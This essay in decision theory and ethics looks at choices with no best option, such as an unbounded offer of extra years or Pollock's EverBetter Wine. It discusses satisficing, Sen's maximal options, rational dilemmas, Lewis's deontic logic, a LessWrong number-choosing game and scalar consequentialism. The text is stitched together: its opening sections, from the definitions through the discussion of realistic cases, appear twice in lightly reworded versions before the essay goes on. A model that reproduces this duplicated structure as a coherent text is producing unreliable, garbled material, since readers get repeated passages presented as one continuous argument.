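# Satisficing when no best option exists

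## What does it mean for a choice to have no best option?

Some choices have no best option, because for every option there is a better one. For example, a person might be offered any finite number *n* of extra good years of life, which she can receive without making anyone else worse off. If more good years are always better for her, then whatever *n* she chooses, *n* + 1 would have been better. She cannot choose to live forever, because the offer covers only finite numbers.

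Philosophers have described versions of this choice with different prizes. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker imagines a genie who grants any degree of well-being a person names, and Michael Slote has a version with a fountain of youth. The usual advice in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to take the best option available. Nobody can follow that advice in these cases because no option is best, and philosophers disagree about what a sensible person should do instead. One proposal is to settle for an option that is good enough.

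The *option set* is everything the agent can choose, here the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *best option* is at least as good as every other option in the set. If numbers measure how good the options are, those numbers may have a *supremum*, which is the smallest number that no option's value exceeds, even if no option reaches it. *Maximizing* is the view that one must choose an option that no alternative is better than. *Satisficing* is choosing an option because it is good enough, even though a better one may be available. An *ever-better case* is a choice in which every option, or every option worth considering, has a better alternative.

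The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s was looking for a realistic account of how people decide with little information and limited ability to calculate. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture that his decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative she should find, searches, and takes the first alternative that meets it.

Simon's searcher may well have a best option that she has not found. The lifespan offer, by contrast, is what Tucker calls "transparent", meaning that the agent knows precisely what her options are and how they rank. The person with the offer knows that a longer life is better, so if she settles for less than she could have had, she cannot plead ignorance.

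"Good enough" also needs a standard. A *comparative threshold* is set relative to the best option, such as within five years of it or at least 90 percent of its value. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of value, such as eighty good years, whatever the alternatives. Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond* draws a similar distinction between an option's relative and absolute merits.

### How values can rise without reaching a top

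Ever-better cases differ in how the values change along the list, and this affects what an agent can lose by stopping.

Suppose first that the *n*th option is worth *n*/(*n*+1). The values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep rising but never reach their supremum, 1. No option is best, but the *n*th option falls short of 1 by only 1/(*n*+1), which soon becomes trivial as *n* grows. An agent who picks option 99, for example, gets 0.99 and would have gained less than 0.01 more by picking any later option.

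Now let the *n*th option be worth *n*, so the values have no finite upper bound. Someone who chooses option 99 passes up an option worth a thousand more and another worth a thousand times as much. The same is true of someone who chooses option one billion.

The lifespan offer can take either form. Someone for whom each further year matters less than the one before might value *n* years at something like *n*/(*n*+1), while someone for whom every year counts the same would value them at *n*. Both valuations rank the options in the same order, and that order alone rules out a best option. The numbers also measure how much someone loses by choosing one option instead of a better one.

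The philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever, and asked when we should drink it (*Noûs*, 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose the owner is immortal, and the wine is worth *n* if she opens it on day *n* and nothing if she never opens it. Each day she has a good reason to wait until tomorrow, but if she acts on that reason every day, she never drinks the wine. Satan's Apple, a puzzle about an apple cut into infinitely many slices, has the same structure.

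| Option | Bounded value, *n*/(*n*+1) | Unbounded value, *n* | EverBetter Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *n* = 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| *n* = 99 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| *n* = 999 | 0.999 | 999 | 999 |
| Going on forever | not on offer | not on offer | 0 |
| Supremum | 1 | no finite one | no finite one |

The wine case differs from the others in the row for going on forever. If the genie added an endless good life to the lifespan offer, that would presumably be the best option, and there would be no puzzle. The owner of the wine already has the option of waiting forever, and it is her worst.

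### Why a finite choice is different

A finite list of options always has a best option if the agent's ranking of them has no cycles and is complete. Having no cycles means that no chain of improvements leads back to where it began. Suppose the agent starts with any option and moves to a better one whenever there is one. Without cycles, she never returns to an option she has left, so on a finite list she must eventually reach an option that no other option is better than. Completeness means that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. The option she reaches is therefore at least as good as every other, so it is a best option.

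Jitendranath credits the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen with the result that a complete ranking guarantees a best option if and only if it has no cycles. Jitendranath assumes finite sets throughout, and the result depends on that assumption. The lifespan offer has infinitely many options, so even though the ranking is complete and has no cycles, the agent can keep moving to a better option forever.

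An infinite set of options can still have a best one. Someone who may pour any amount of wine up to and including one liter has infinitely many amounts to choose from, but if more is better, the full liter is best. A best option always exists when the set of options is compact and the value function is continuous, a theorem credited to Karl Weierstrass. Roughly, a set is compact if no sequence of options in it can get arbitrarily close to something outside it or go off to infinity. A value function is continuous if options very close together have values very close together.

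The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. Because the set is compact, some subsequence converges to an option in the set. Because value is continuous, that option's value equals the supremum, so no option is better.

Either condition can fail. If the pourer must stop short of a full liter, her set of options is not compact, because the amounts approach one liter but don't include it, and she has no best option. The set in the lifespan offer is not compact either, because the numbers have no upper bound. For the wine, it is natural to count "never" as the limit of drinking later and later, and including it makes the set compact. Continuity fails instead, because the value rises with each day of waiting but is zero at the limit.

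The theorem's condition is sufficient for a best option to exist, but not necessary. An endless list whose *n*th item is worth 1/*n* has a best option, the first item. So an ever-better case with a consistent ranking requires an infinite option set, but not every infinite option set produces such a case.

### Incomplete rankings, cycles and Sen's maximal options

A choice can lack a best option in two other ways, both of which can arise with only a few alternatives. The philosophical literature on them is larger, and it is tempting to borrow its solutions.

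One reason a choice can have no best option is that the ranking of its options is incomplete. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, describes a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Even after thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf cannot judge that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. He does not think they are equally good either. Neither option is best, because a best option must be at least as good as the other.

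Sen responds by separating two ideas that people often confuse. An option is *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every alternative. It is *maximal* if no alternative is better. Every best option is maximal, but in Ashraf's case both options are maximal and neither is best. Sen holds that being maximal is enough for a reasoned choice, and that Ashraf may sensibly take either option. He makes the same point about Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better. Choosing either haystack would have been far better than starving. In an earlier article, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen used the term "decisional inescapability" for the underlying pressure that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

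Ever-better cases have neither a best option nor a maximal one for the agent to fall back on. For any number of years *n*, the option *n*+1 is strictly better, so *n* is not maximal. Relaxing "best" to "not bettered" helps Ashraf because his difficulty is a missing comparison. The person with the lifespan offer has options that are all comparable, and each is worse than some other option. She therefore cannot maximize, even in the weaker sense that requires only a maximal option.

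The other way is a cyclic ranking. An agent might hold that *a* is better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. Every option then has a better alternative, as in the lifespan offer, so there is no maximal option. But moving from each option to a better one takes this agent back to where she started after three steps, which suggests that something is wrong with her ranking. The person choosing years of life has an orderly ranking and never comes back to a number she has left. She has no best option because the list of numbers has no end.

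Jitendranath proposes treating all the options in the top cycle as though they were equally good and picking any of them. (Incomplete rankings, however, do leave the agent without a rationally justified choice, Jitendranath argues against Sen.) The proposal for cycles doesn't help when there is always a better option. It chains comparisons together, so that *a* counts as at least as good as *c* because *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*. Chaining comparisons between lifespans only confirms that more years are better, so it never makes fifty years count as at least as good as sixty.

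A rule that Jitendranath attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi has the same problem. It lets an agent who has several permissible ways of valuing her options choose any option that is best on at least one of them. If every permissible valuation ranks more years above fewer, no option is best on any of them.

### Are there any such choices?

A fair objection is that these cases are imaginary. Genies do not exist, wine does not improve forever, and real people have finitely many options. If so, every real choice with a complete and consistent ranking has a best option, and decision theory can ignore cases in which every option has a better one.

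For some examples the objection is plainly right. A person told to take any sum below $100 would have no best option if money came in arbitrarily small amounts, but it comes in cents, so she should take $99.99. The wine example also has a best option if the owner can die. Suppose she has a one in ten thousand risk of dying each day and wants the highest expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Planning to drink on day *n* is then worth *n* × 0.9999ⁿ, which peaks at around 10,000 days, so she should open the bottle after about 27 years.

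But the rescue depends on how fast the wine improves. Suppose its value grows by 1 percent a day instead of by a fixed amount. Each day's delay then multiplies the expected value by 1.01 × 0.9999, or about 1.0099. Because this is more than 1, every later date is better than every earlier one, even though she is certain to die eventually and never drinking is still worth nothing. Trustees face much the same problem if their endowment's returns more than make up for its yearly risk of collapse and they care only about the expected sum they finally spend. A ceiling on the value, or a last possible date, would restore a best option. Whether there is such a ceiling is a question about what is valuable, and it seems odd to settle it just to protect a theory.

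Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make a similar complaint in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They work through six puzzles about infinite decisions, one of them a relative of EverBetter Wine, and consider restricting decision theory so that it does not apply to these puzzles. One could ban choices with infinitely many options, insist that rational agents have an upper bound on how much they value anything, and ignore cases in which agents divide their beliefs among infinitely many possibilities. They regard this only as a "potential last resort". They find these restrictions ad hoc and want a solution that reflects what the puzzles have in common.

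I think they are right about the bans, and the examples above give further reasons. An upper bound on value would not rule out the *n*/(*n*+1) case, where value never exceeds 1 and there is still no best option. A ban on infinite option sets would rule out every consistently ranked case with no best option, but it would also rule out the choice of how much wine to pour, which has infinitely many options and a best one.

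## What does it mean for a choice to have no best option?

Some choices have no best option, because for every option there is a better one. For example, a person might be offered exactly the number of further good years she names, without making anyone else worse off. She can name any finite number, but she cannot ask to live forever. If more good years are always better for her, then whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better.

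Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who grants any degree of well-being one names, and Michael Slote has a similar case with a fountain of youth. The usual advice in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to take the best option available. Nobody can follow this advice in these cases because there is no best option, and philosophers disagree about what a sensible person should do instead. One proposal is to settle for an option that is good enough.

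The *option set* is everything the agent can choose in a given situation, here the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *best option* is at least as good as every other option in the set. If numbers measure how good the options are, those numbers may have a *supremum*, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, whether or not any option reaches it. *Maximizing* is the view that one must choose an option with no better alternative. *Satisficing* is choosing an option because it is good enough, even if a better one may be available. An *ever-better case* is a choice in which every option, or every option worth considering, has a better alternative.

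The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s sought a realistic account of how people decide with little information and limited ability to calculate. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture that his decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative she should find, searches, and takes the first alternative that meets it.

Simon's searcher may well have a best option that she has not found. Tucker calls a situation "transparent" when the agent knows precisely what her options are and how they rank. The lifespan offer, in contrast to Simon's search, is transparent because the person knows every option and knows that more is better. If she settles for less than she could have had, ignorance cannot excuse her.

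"Good enough" also needs a standard. A *comparative threshold* is set relative to the best option, such as within five years of it or at least 90 percent of its value. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of value, such as eighty good years, whatever the alternatives. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath draws a similar distinction between an option's relative and absolute merits.

### How values can rise without reaching a top

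Ever-better cases differ in how the values change along the list, which affects what an agent can lose by stopping.

Suppose that the *n*th option is worth *n*/(*n*+1). The values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep rising toward their supremum, 1, but never reach it, so no option is best. The *n*th option falls short of 1 by 1/(*n*+1), so the amount an agent could gain by choosing a later option soon becomes trivial. For example, an agent who picks option 99 gets 0.99, and any later option would give her less than 0.01 more.

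Now suppose the *n*th option is worth *n*. The values then have no finite upper bound. Someone who stops at 99 has passed up an option worth a thousand more and another worth a thousand times as much, and so has someone who stops at a billion.

The lifespan offer can take either form. Someone for whom each further year matters less than the one before might value *n* years at something like *n*/(*n*+1), while someone for whom every year counts the same would value them at *n*. Both rank the options in the same order, and that order alone rules out a best option. The numerical values are needed to measure how much a person loses by choosing one option over a better one.

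The philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it (*Noûs*, 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose the owner is immortal, and the wine is worth *n* if she opens it on day *n* and nothing if she never opens it. Each day she has a good reason to wait until tomorrow, but if she acts on that reason every day, she never drinks the wine. Satan's Apple, a puzzle about an apple cut into infinitely many slices, has the same structure.

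| Option | Bounded value, *n*/(*n*+1) | Unbounded value, *n* | EverBetter Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *n* = 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| *n* = 99 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| *n* = 999 | 0.999 | 999 | 999 |
| Going on forever | not on offer | not on offer | 0 |
| Supremum | 1 | no finite one | no finite one |

If the lifespan offer also included an endless good life, that would presumably be the best option, which would resolve the puzzle. The owner of the wine can already choose to keep it forever, but that is her worst option.

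### Why a finite choice is different

A finite list of options always has a best option if the agent's ranking has no cycles and is complete. A ranking has no cycles if no chain of improvements ever leads back to where it began. It is complete if, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose the agent starts with any option on the list and keeps moving to a better one whenever there is one. Without cycles, she never returns to an option she has left, so on a finite list she must eventually stop. No option is better than the one where she stops. If the ranking is also complete, that option is at least as good as every other, which makes it a best option.

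Jitendranath credits the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen with the result that, given a complete ranking, the absence of cycles is necessary and sufficient to guarantee a best option in finite sets. The result doesn't cover the lifespan offer, which has infinitely many options. The ranking there is complete and has no cycles, but the agent can always move to a better option.

An infinite set of options can still have a best one. Someone who may pour any amount of wine up to and including one liter has infinitely many options, and if more is better, the full liter is best. The extreme value theorem guarantees a best option whenever the set of options is compact and the value function is continuous. Roughly, a set is compact if no sequence of options in it can approach a limit outside it or go off to infinity. A value function is continuous if options very close together have values very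 close together.

The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. Because the set is compact, a subsequence converges to an option in the set. Because value is continuous, that option's value equals the supremum, so no option is better.

Either condition can fail. If the pourer must stop short of the full liter, she has no best option, because the amounts she may pour approach one liter but don't include it. The numbers in the lifespan offer have no upper bound. In the wine case, we can naturally count "never" as the limit of drinking later and later, which makes the set of options compact. But the values rise day after day and drop to zero at that limit, so the condition on values fails.

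The theorem's condition is sufficient for a best option to exist, but not necessary. For example, an endless list whose *n*th item is worth 1/*n* has a best option, the first item. So a consistent ranking yields an ever-better case only if the option set is infinite, but many infinite option sets still have a best option.

### Incomplete rankings, cycles and Sen's maximal options

An agent can also lack a best option because her ranking has gaps or runs in a circle. Either can happen with only a few options. Philosophers have proposed remedies for both problems, and these may also apply to other choices with no best option.

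Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives an example of a ranking with a gap. A man named Ashraf can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf cannot judge that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. He does not think them equally good either. Neither option is best, because a best option must be at least as good as the other, and he cannot judge that either one is.

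Sen responds by distinguishing optimal options from maximal ones, which people often confuse. An option is *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. Every best option is maximal, but in Ashraf's case both options are maximal and neither is best. Sen holds that being maximal is enough for a reasoned choice, so Ashraf may sensibly take either. He makes the same point about Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better. Either haystack would have been far better than starving. Sen's earlier article *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the pressure people face when they have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

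Ever-better cases also lack a best option, but the same treatment does not work for them because they have no maximal option either. For any number of years *n*, the option *n*+1 is strictly better, so no option is maximal. Relaxing "best" to "not bettered" helps Ashraf because his difficulty is a missing comparison, but it does not help the person with the lifespan offer, who can compare all her options and for whom each is worse than some other. She therefore cannot maximize, even in the weaker sense that requires only a maximal option.

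A ranking runs in a circle when an agent holds, for instance, that *a* is better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. Every option then has a better alternative, so there is no maximal option, as in the lifespan offer, but for a different reason. If this agent keeps moving to a better option, she is back where she started after three steps, which suggests that something is wrong with her ranking. The person choosing years of life has a perfectly orderly ranking and never returns to a number she has left. She has no best option because the list of numbers has no end.

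For cycles, Jitendranath proposes treating all the options in the top cycle as though they were equally good and picking any of them. (Jitendranath argues, against Sen, that incomplete rankings do leave the agent without a rationally justified choice.) The proposal for cycles doesn't help in an ever-better case. It works by chaining comparisons, so that *a* counts as at least as good as *c* because *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*. Chaining comparisons between lifespans only repeats that more years are better, and never makes fifty years count as at least as good as sixty.

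A rule that Jitendranath attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi fails here too. The rule lets an agent with several permissible valuations of her options choose any option that is best on at least one of those valuations. If every permissible valuation ranks more years above fewer, no option is best on any of them.

### Are there any such choices?

One could fairly object that these cases are unrealistic. Genies do not exist, wine does not improve forever, and real people have finitely many options. If so, every real choice with a complete and consistent ranking has a best option, and decision theory can ignore cases where the options keep getting better.

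For some examples the objection is plainly right. A person who may take any sum below $100 would have no best option if money came in arbitrarily small amounts, but it comes in cents, so she should take $99.99. The wine example also has a best option if the owner is mortal. Suppose she has a one in ten thousand risk of dying each day and wants the highest expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Planning to drink on day *n* is then worth *n* × 0.9999ⁿ, which peaks at around 10,000 days, so she should open the bottle after about 27 years.

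But this solution depends on how fast the wine improves. If its value grows by 1 percent a day instead of by a fixed amount, each day's delay multiplies the expected value by 1.01 × 0.9999, or roughly 1.0099. Every later date is then better than every earlier one, even though she is certain to die eventually. Never drinking the wine is still worth nothing, so no option is best. The trustees of an endowment are in much the same position if its returns more than make up for its yearly risk of collapse and they care only about the expected sum they finally spend. A ceiling on the value, or a last possible date, would restore a best option. But whether there is such a ceiling is a question about what is valuable, and it seems odd to settle it just to protect a theory.

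Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make a similar complaint in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They work through six puzzles about infinite decisions, one of them a relative of EverBetter Wine, and consider restricting decision theory so that it does not apply to these puzzles. One could exclude choices with infinitely many options, require rational agents to have an upper bound on how much they value anything, and ignore cases in which agents divide their beliefs among infinitely many possibilities. They regard this only as a "potential last resort". They find the restrictions ad hoc and want a solution that reflects what the puzzles have in common.

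The bans also exclude either too little or too much. An upper bound on value doesn't rule out the *n*/(*n*+1) case, where value never exceeds 1 and there is still no best option. A ban on infinite option sets would rule out every consistently ranked case with no best option, but it would also rule out the choice of how much wine to pour, which has infinitely many options and an obvious answer.

A finite list can be nearly as awkward if it is long enough. If the lifespan offer has a cap and the agent knows it, she names that number and the difficulty is gone. But the only limit might be that she must write her number on one sheet of paper. Only finitely many legible inscriptions fit on a sheet, so there is a largest number she could name, but she is unlikely to know which it is. A page full of nines gives a large number, a tower of exponents gives a vastly larger one, and a cleverer notation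 would give one larger still. In practice she faces the same problem as before, because a better option always seems available and she has no obvious place to stop.

Chess is a less fanciful example. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and count chess among the problems too large for any mind or machine to identify the best option. Simon saw two ways to cope with such problems. One is to find the optimum for a simplified world, and the other is to find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Capping the lifespan offer at a convenient number takes the first approach. Naming the cap is then the best answer to the simplified problem, but how well it answers the original one depends on how good a guess the cap was.

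A chess player has an excuse for settling that the person with the uncapped offer lacks. Tucker reports a consensus that someone who does not know all her options may appropriately take the best one she is aware of, provided it is good enough. This applies to the chess player, and probably to the woman with the sheet of paper. Either of them might even choose the best option by luck, whereas the person with the uncapped offer knows before naming a number that there is no best one.

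## If no option is best, is every choice wrong?

Whether a maximizer must condemn every answer to the lifespan offer depends on how she states her view. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* gives the usual formulation for moral choices, on which an act is right if none of the agent's alternatives at the time would produce more value, and wrong otherwise. A larger number would always have produced more value, so under this formulation every number is wrong, however large.

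A more cautious maximizer might claim only that if there is a best option, one must take it. The lifespan offer has no best option, so this rule does not apply to it and condemns nothing. The two formulations agree whenever a best option exists, which is probably why people seldom notice the difference. It shows up only when someone removes the cap from the offer:

| Statement of the view | Offer capped at 100 years | Offer with no cap |
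|---|---|---|
| An act is right only if nothing better is available | Only 100 is right | No number is right |
| If there is a best option, take it | Take 100 | No verdict |
| More good years make a better choice | 100 ranks first | Every number ranks below a larger one |

Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that favors the cautious version. You are choosing an outfit for a party from a finite wardrobe, and your green pants go better with any combination of your other clothes than your other pants do, so you should wear them. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one has the highest utility (a numerical measure of how much you value an outcome), and you ought to choose such an outfit. It must include the green pants, because swapping them into any outfit without them would improve it. With infinitely many outfits, there might be no highest utility, and they point out that you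 then need not be required to reach it.

However, the cautious rule does not make it wrong to ask for one extra year when a thousand were available, even though that seems to be a mistake. A maximizer who wants to criticize this choice has to add to the rule or return to the stronger formulation.

### The argument for a rational dilemma

A *rational dilemma* is a situation in which every available choice is irrational. The stronger formulation, applied to rationality instead of morality, turns the lifespan offer into one:

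1. It is irrational to take an option when one knows that a better one is available at no extra cost.
2. For every number the person could name, she knows that a larger one is available, would be better and costs no more.
3. Refusing to name a number gets her no extra years, which is worse than naming one.
4. So every choice available to her is irrational.

The second and third premises are part of the case, so the argument depends on the first. Tucker sets out two principles that together support it, both popular among critics of satisficing. According to Sufficiency, if one option is better than a "good enough" alternative, we have some reason to choose the better one. According to Necessity, if we have a reason to choose one option over a second, choosing the second is appropriate only if we have a countervailing consideration, such as a duty not to violate someone's rights. The person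 with the offer has a reason to say 81 instead of 80. Her answer affects nobody else, so it is hard to see what could count in favor of 80.

According to Tucker, the philosopher Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that when no option is optimal, any choice is irrational. Tucker sees some merit in this view, but adds that many philosophers, including Pollock and Slote, have found it obvious that a person may rationally choose some arbitrarily high degree of well-being.

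Tucker's own scheme suggests a way to defend them. It counts the absence of a best option, along with family ties and other people's rights, as a consideration that can justify taking less than one could have. If that is correct, the person with the offer has a countervailing consideration after all, and the first premise needs an exception for her.

But the absence of a best option works differently from the other considerations. My tie to my family can favor an option that is better for them over one that is better overall. The absence of a best option doesn't favor 80 over 81, because there is no best option whichever number she names. It explains why she has to stop at a number lower than one she could have had, but not why she should stop at 80. Philosophers on the permissive side think a reason to stop somewhere is enough. Those who accept the dilemma will ask what reason she has to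 name 80 instead of 81, and she doesn't have one.

An obvious objection to the dilemma is that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. If rationality requires the person to avoid irrational choices, and all her choices are irrational, it requires something she cannot do. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore reject the first premise.

A defender of the dilemma could reply that each criticism of the chooser is about something she could have done. She said 80 and could have said 81, but she could not have avoided all such criticisms at once. To show that rationality demands the impossible, the objector must also assume that if someone ought to do each of several things, she ought to do all of them. People who believe in moral dilemmas already have a motive to doubt that assumption, since someone who has made two promises and can keep only one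 may be obliged to keep each without being obliged to keep both.

This reply works for demands like "name more than 80", but "do not choose irrationally" is a single demand, and she cannot meet it. The defender could instead treat "irrational" as a low grade, without implying that she has failed to do something required of her. Every answer on a test can get a low grade. But then "every choice is irrational" seems to mean only that every choice is worse than some other choice, which nobody in the debate denies.

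### Obligations that conflict only when taken together

The logic of obligation has a closely related problem. Many theories rank possible worlds, or complete ways that things might go, from better to worse. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* describes a tradition, begun by Danielsson in 1968 and Hansson in 1969, in which B is obligatory given A whenever B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. David Lewis gives an example in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic* (online edition 2009). You ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped, because someone helps you in the best of the remaining worlds.

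This rule gives contradictory results if there are no best worlds. None of the worlds that the person with the lifespan offer could bring about is best. It is therefore true that she says seven in all the best worlds, because there is no best world in which she doesn't. For the same reason, it is true that she doesn't say seven in any of them. The rule therefore makes it obligatory both to say seven and not to say it, and likewise for everything else.

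Logicians can prevent this by adopting the *limit assumption*, roughly that there are always some best worlds among those under consideration. The linguistics article *The Limit Assumption* credits Lewis with formulating it in 1973 and 1981, and says theorists use it to replace a complicated definition of necessity with a simple one. Lewis objected to the assumption in *Counterfactuals* (1973), and his definition of obligation does without it. In simplified form, something is obligatory if it is true at some world and at every world at least as good as that one.

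Under Lewis's definition, the person ought to name a number greater than 10, because in every world at least as good as the one in which she says 11, she says 11 or more. The same reasoning applies to any number *n*, so she ought to name a number greater than *n*. She can meet any one of these obligations, or any thousand of them, by naming a large enough number. But she cannot meet them all, because whatever number she names, she was also obliged to name a greater one.

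The definition also forbids each particular number. She ought not to say 80, because there is a world where she says 81, and she doesn't say 80 in that world or in any world at least as good. Yet she ought to name some number, because naming any number is better than refusing. This conflict is close to Sorensen's dilemma. More strangely, she is permitted to name an even number even though each one is forbidden, because for any number she names, there is a better world where her number is even.

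None of this is a contradiction in the ordinary sense. Discussing a system of Lewis's that includes the limit assumption, Loewer and Belzer remark in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that accepting or rejecting the assumption does not affect what is valid. The example suggests why, since a single formula can mention only finitely many of the person's obligations, and she can always meet finitely many "more than *n*" obligations together.

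Alan McMichael thought the logic had unacceptable results and blamed Lewis's definition. Suppose that only the total balance of good over evil matters, and that good can exist in any amount. Then for any world in which Jesse doesn't rob the bank, there is a world at least as good in which he does, because enough good happens elsewhere to make up for the robbery. So Jesse has no obligation to leave the bank alone. In *Reply to McMichael*, Lewis (1978) agreed that this follows but blamed the ranking instead. He argued that people who really believe only the total matters ought to think that little is obligatory and much is permissible, and that the logic only derives what their view implies.

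Lewis also described a different ranking. It puts worlds with fewer sins first and uses the total good only to break ties. There is still no best world, because among worlds with equally few sins the total good can always be higher. But now a great deal is obligatory, since no amount of good makes up for an extra sin. So a moral theory can have no best option and still rule some things out firmly. If the genie offered extra years with or without a murder, this ranking would forbid the murder, though it would not help the person decide on a number. (Lewis's topic was what ought to be the case, as he noted, and not what a particular person ought to do, but he expected parallel questions to come up there.)

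Lewis's conditional obligations also show that a cap on the number would be enough to give her an answer. Given that she names a number no greater than 80, she ought to say 80. But the ranking gives her no reason to accept that cap or any other.

### Does perfect rationality exist?

Chris Leong's *The Number Choosing Game* (2016), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name casebash, uses a similar case to argue that perfect rationality does not always exist. A player names any finite number *x*, gains *x* units of utility, and the game ends. Naming a larger number takes no extra time or effort. A player who names *x* + 1 is more rational than one who names *x* and otherwise behaves the same. If perfect rationality is the ability to maximize utility, then no player is perfectly rational, because there is no highest number.

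When a reader blamed the result on unbounded utility, Leong replied that it still holds if players may name any number below 100. He did not claim that the result applies to the real world, where time is limited and long numbers take a while to say.

Several commenters thought the argument proved little. dxu objected that it begs the question by defining rationality as maximizing utility and then describing a world with no maximum. Vaniver compared the game to linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. A linear program can have no finite optimum, and the right response is to report that and move on. But Silver_Swift replied that the player still has to name a number after reporting this.

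The best reply came from a user called gjm, who saw no reason to define "rational" as always taking the optimal action. One action can be more rational than another even if none is most rational. Leong accepted this last point but said that by perfect rationality he meant being more rational than any other agent, which leaves little to disagree about. Leong's argument shows that nobody can be perfectly rational in his sense in this game, but it doesn't show that every player is irrational, just as the lack of a largest number doesn't make every number small.

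Leong's follow-up, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, is more troubling for the view that a perfectly rational player may stop wherever she likes. On that view, a player who stops at 999 is perfectly rational. But if her only options were 999 and a million, taking 999 would be quite irrational, and it seems odd that adding even better options could make it rational. One could require a "reasonably large" number instead, but Leong saw no objective way to define that. He also imagined a player who starts with a loss of a million, which her winnings offset. If she says 1, she is still down almost a million, though she could have escaped this horrible fate by naming a larger number.

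These examples count against calling 999 perfectly rational, but gjm does not call it that. On gjm's view, we can call 999 a poor choice compared with a million, whatever the other options are.

### What a ranking can tell someone who has to choose

Arntzenius and colleagues give much the same answer as gjm. They argue that when someone has no best option, there is no single answer to what she should do. They distinguish two cases for the lifespan offer.

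In the first, your utility rises with the length of your life but has an upper bound. There is still no exact length you should ask for, but they think you can follow the vague advice to pick a very large number, because it gets you very close to the bound. How large it has to be depends on how quickly your utility levels off. If *n* years are worth *n*/(*n*+1), then 999 years bring you within a thousandth of the bound. If they are worth *n*/(*n*+1000), 999 years get you only about halfway, and you need 999,000 to come equally close.

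In the second case every year is worth as much as the last, so the total value has no upper bound to get close to. The advice to "pick a large number" doesn't help either, unless you arbitrarily stipulate what counts as large. Arntzenius and colleagues recommend ranking the choices instead of asking which are rational without qualification. Someone who asks for one year acts better than someone who asks for none, someone who asks for two acts better still, and so on.

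Ranking choices as more or less rational avoids the dilemma by giving up its first premise. Saying 80 is less rational than saying 81, but it need not be irrational. The ranking also puts a billion years far above one year, whereas under the dilemma both are simply irrational.

The *scalar view* in ethics is similar. According to scalar consequentialists, acts are better or worse depending on how much good they do, and there is no further fact about which are right or wrong. Chappell traces the view to Slote in 1985 and its most recent development to Alastair Norcross in 2020. Both worried that any line between right and wrong would be arbitrary. Norcross also thinks such a line would create reasons that a consequentialist should not recognize. Suppose Joe could give an extra $500 to effective charities, or Jane could give an extra $499, and only Jane's gift would move its giver from acting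 wrongly to acting rightly. A consequentialist should still prefer Joe's gift, because it does more good.

Chappell replies that this shows only that consequentialists do not care about the line for its own sake, and that the line could still mark something real, such as when an agent deserves blame. That may be right, but scalar consequentialism needs no revision to deal with ever-better cases. It never relied on a best option, so it can rank the answers to the lifespan offer as it ranks any other options.

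A common complaint about the scalar view is that it doesn't tell people what to do. Chappell reports Slote's reply that other theories also leave some choices open, since they often permit several options. Slote also replies that a highly moral person, who always prefers the better of two options, can get plenty of guidance from knowing which is better.

Slote's second reply works for an ordinary choice but not for the lifespan offer. If such a person has ten options, she can compare them and take the best. In the lifespan offer, the same preference leads her from 80 to 81, from 81 to 82, and so on without end. His first reply does not fit well either. A theory that permits several options implies that she may take any of them, but a ranking of lifespans contains no permissions, so it doesn't imply that she may stop at 80.

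Norcross has also suggested that in everyday talk an act is "right" if it is better than some alternative that the context makes salient. Naming 80 might then be right when people are thinking about 70 and wrong when they are thinking about 90. But Chappell objects that a line between right and wrong drawn this way has no real importance, so agents would be mistaken to care about it. It would be odd for the person with the offer to settle on a number because of what her friends happened to mention.

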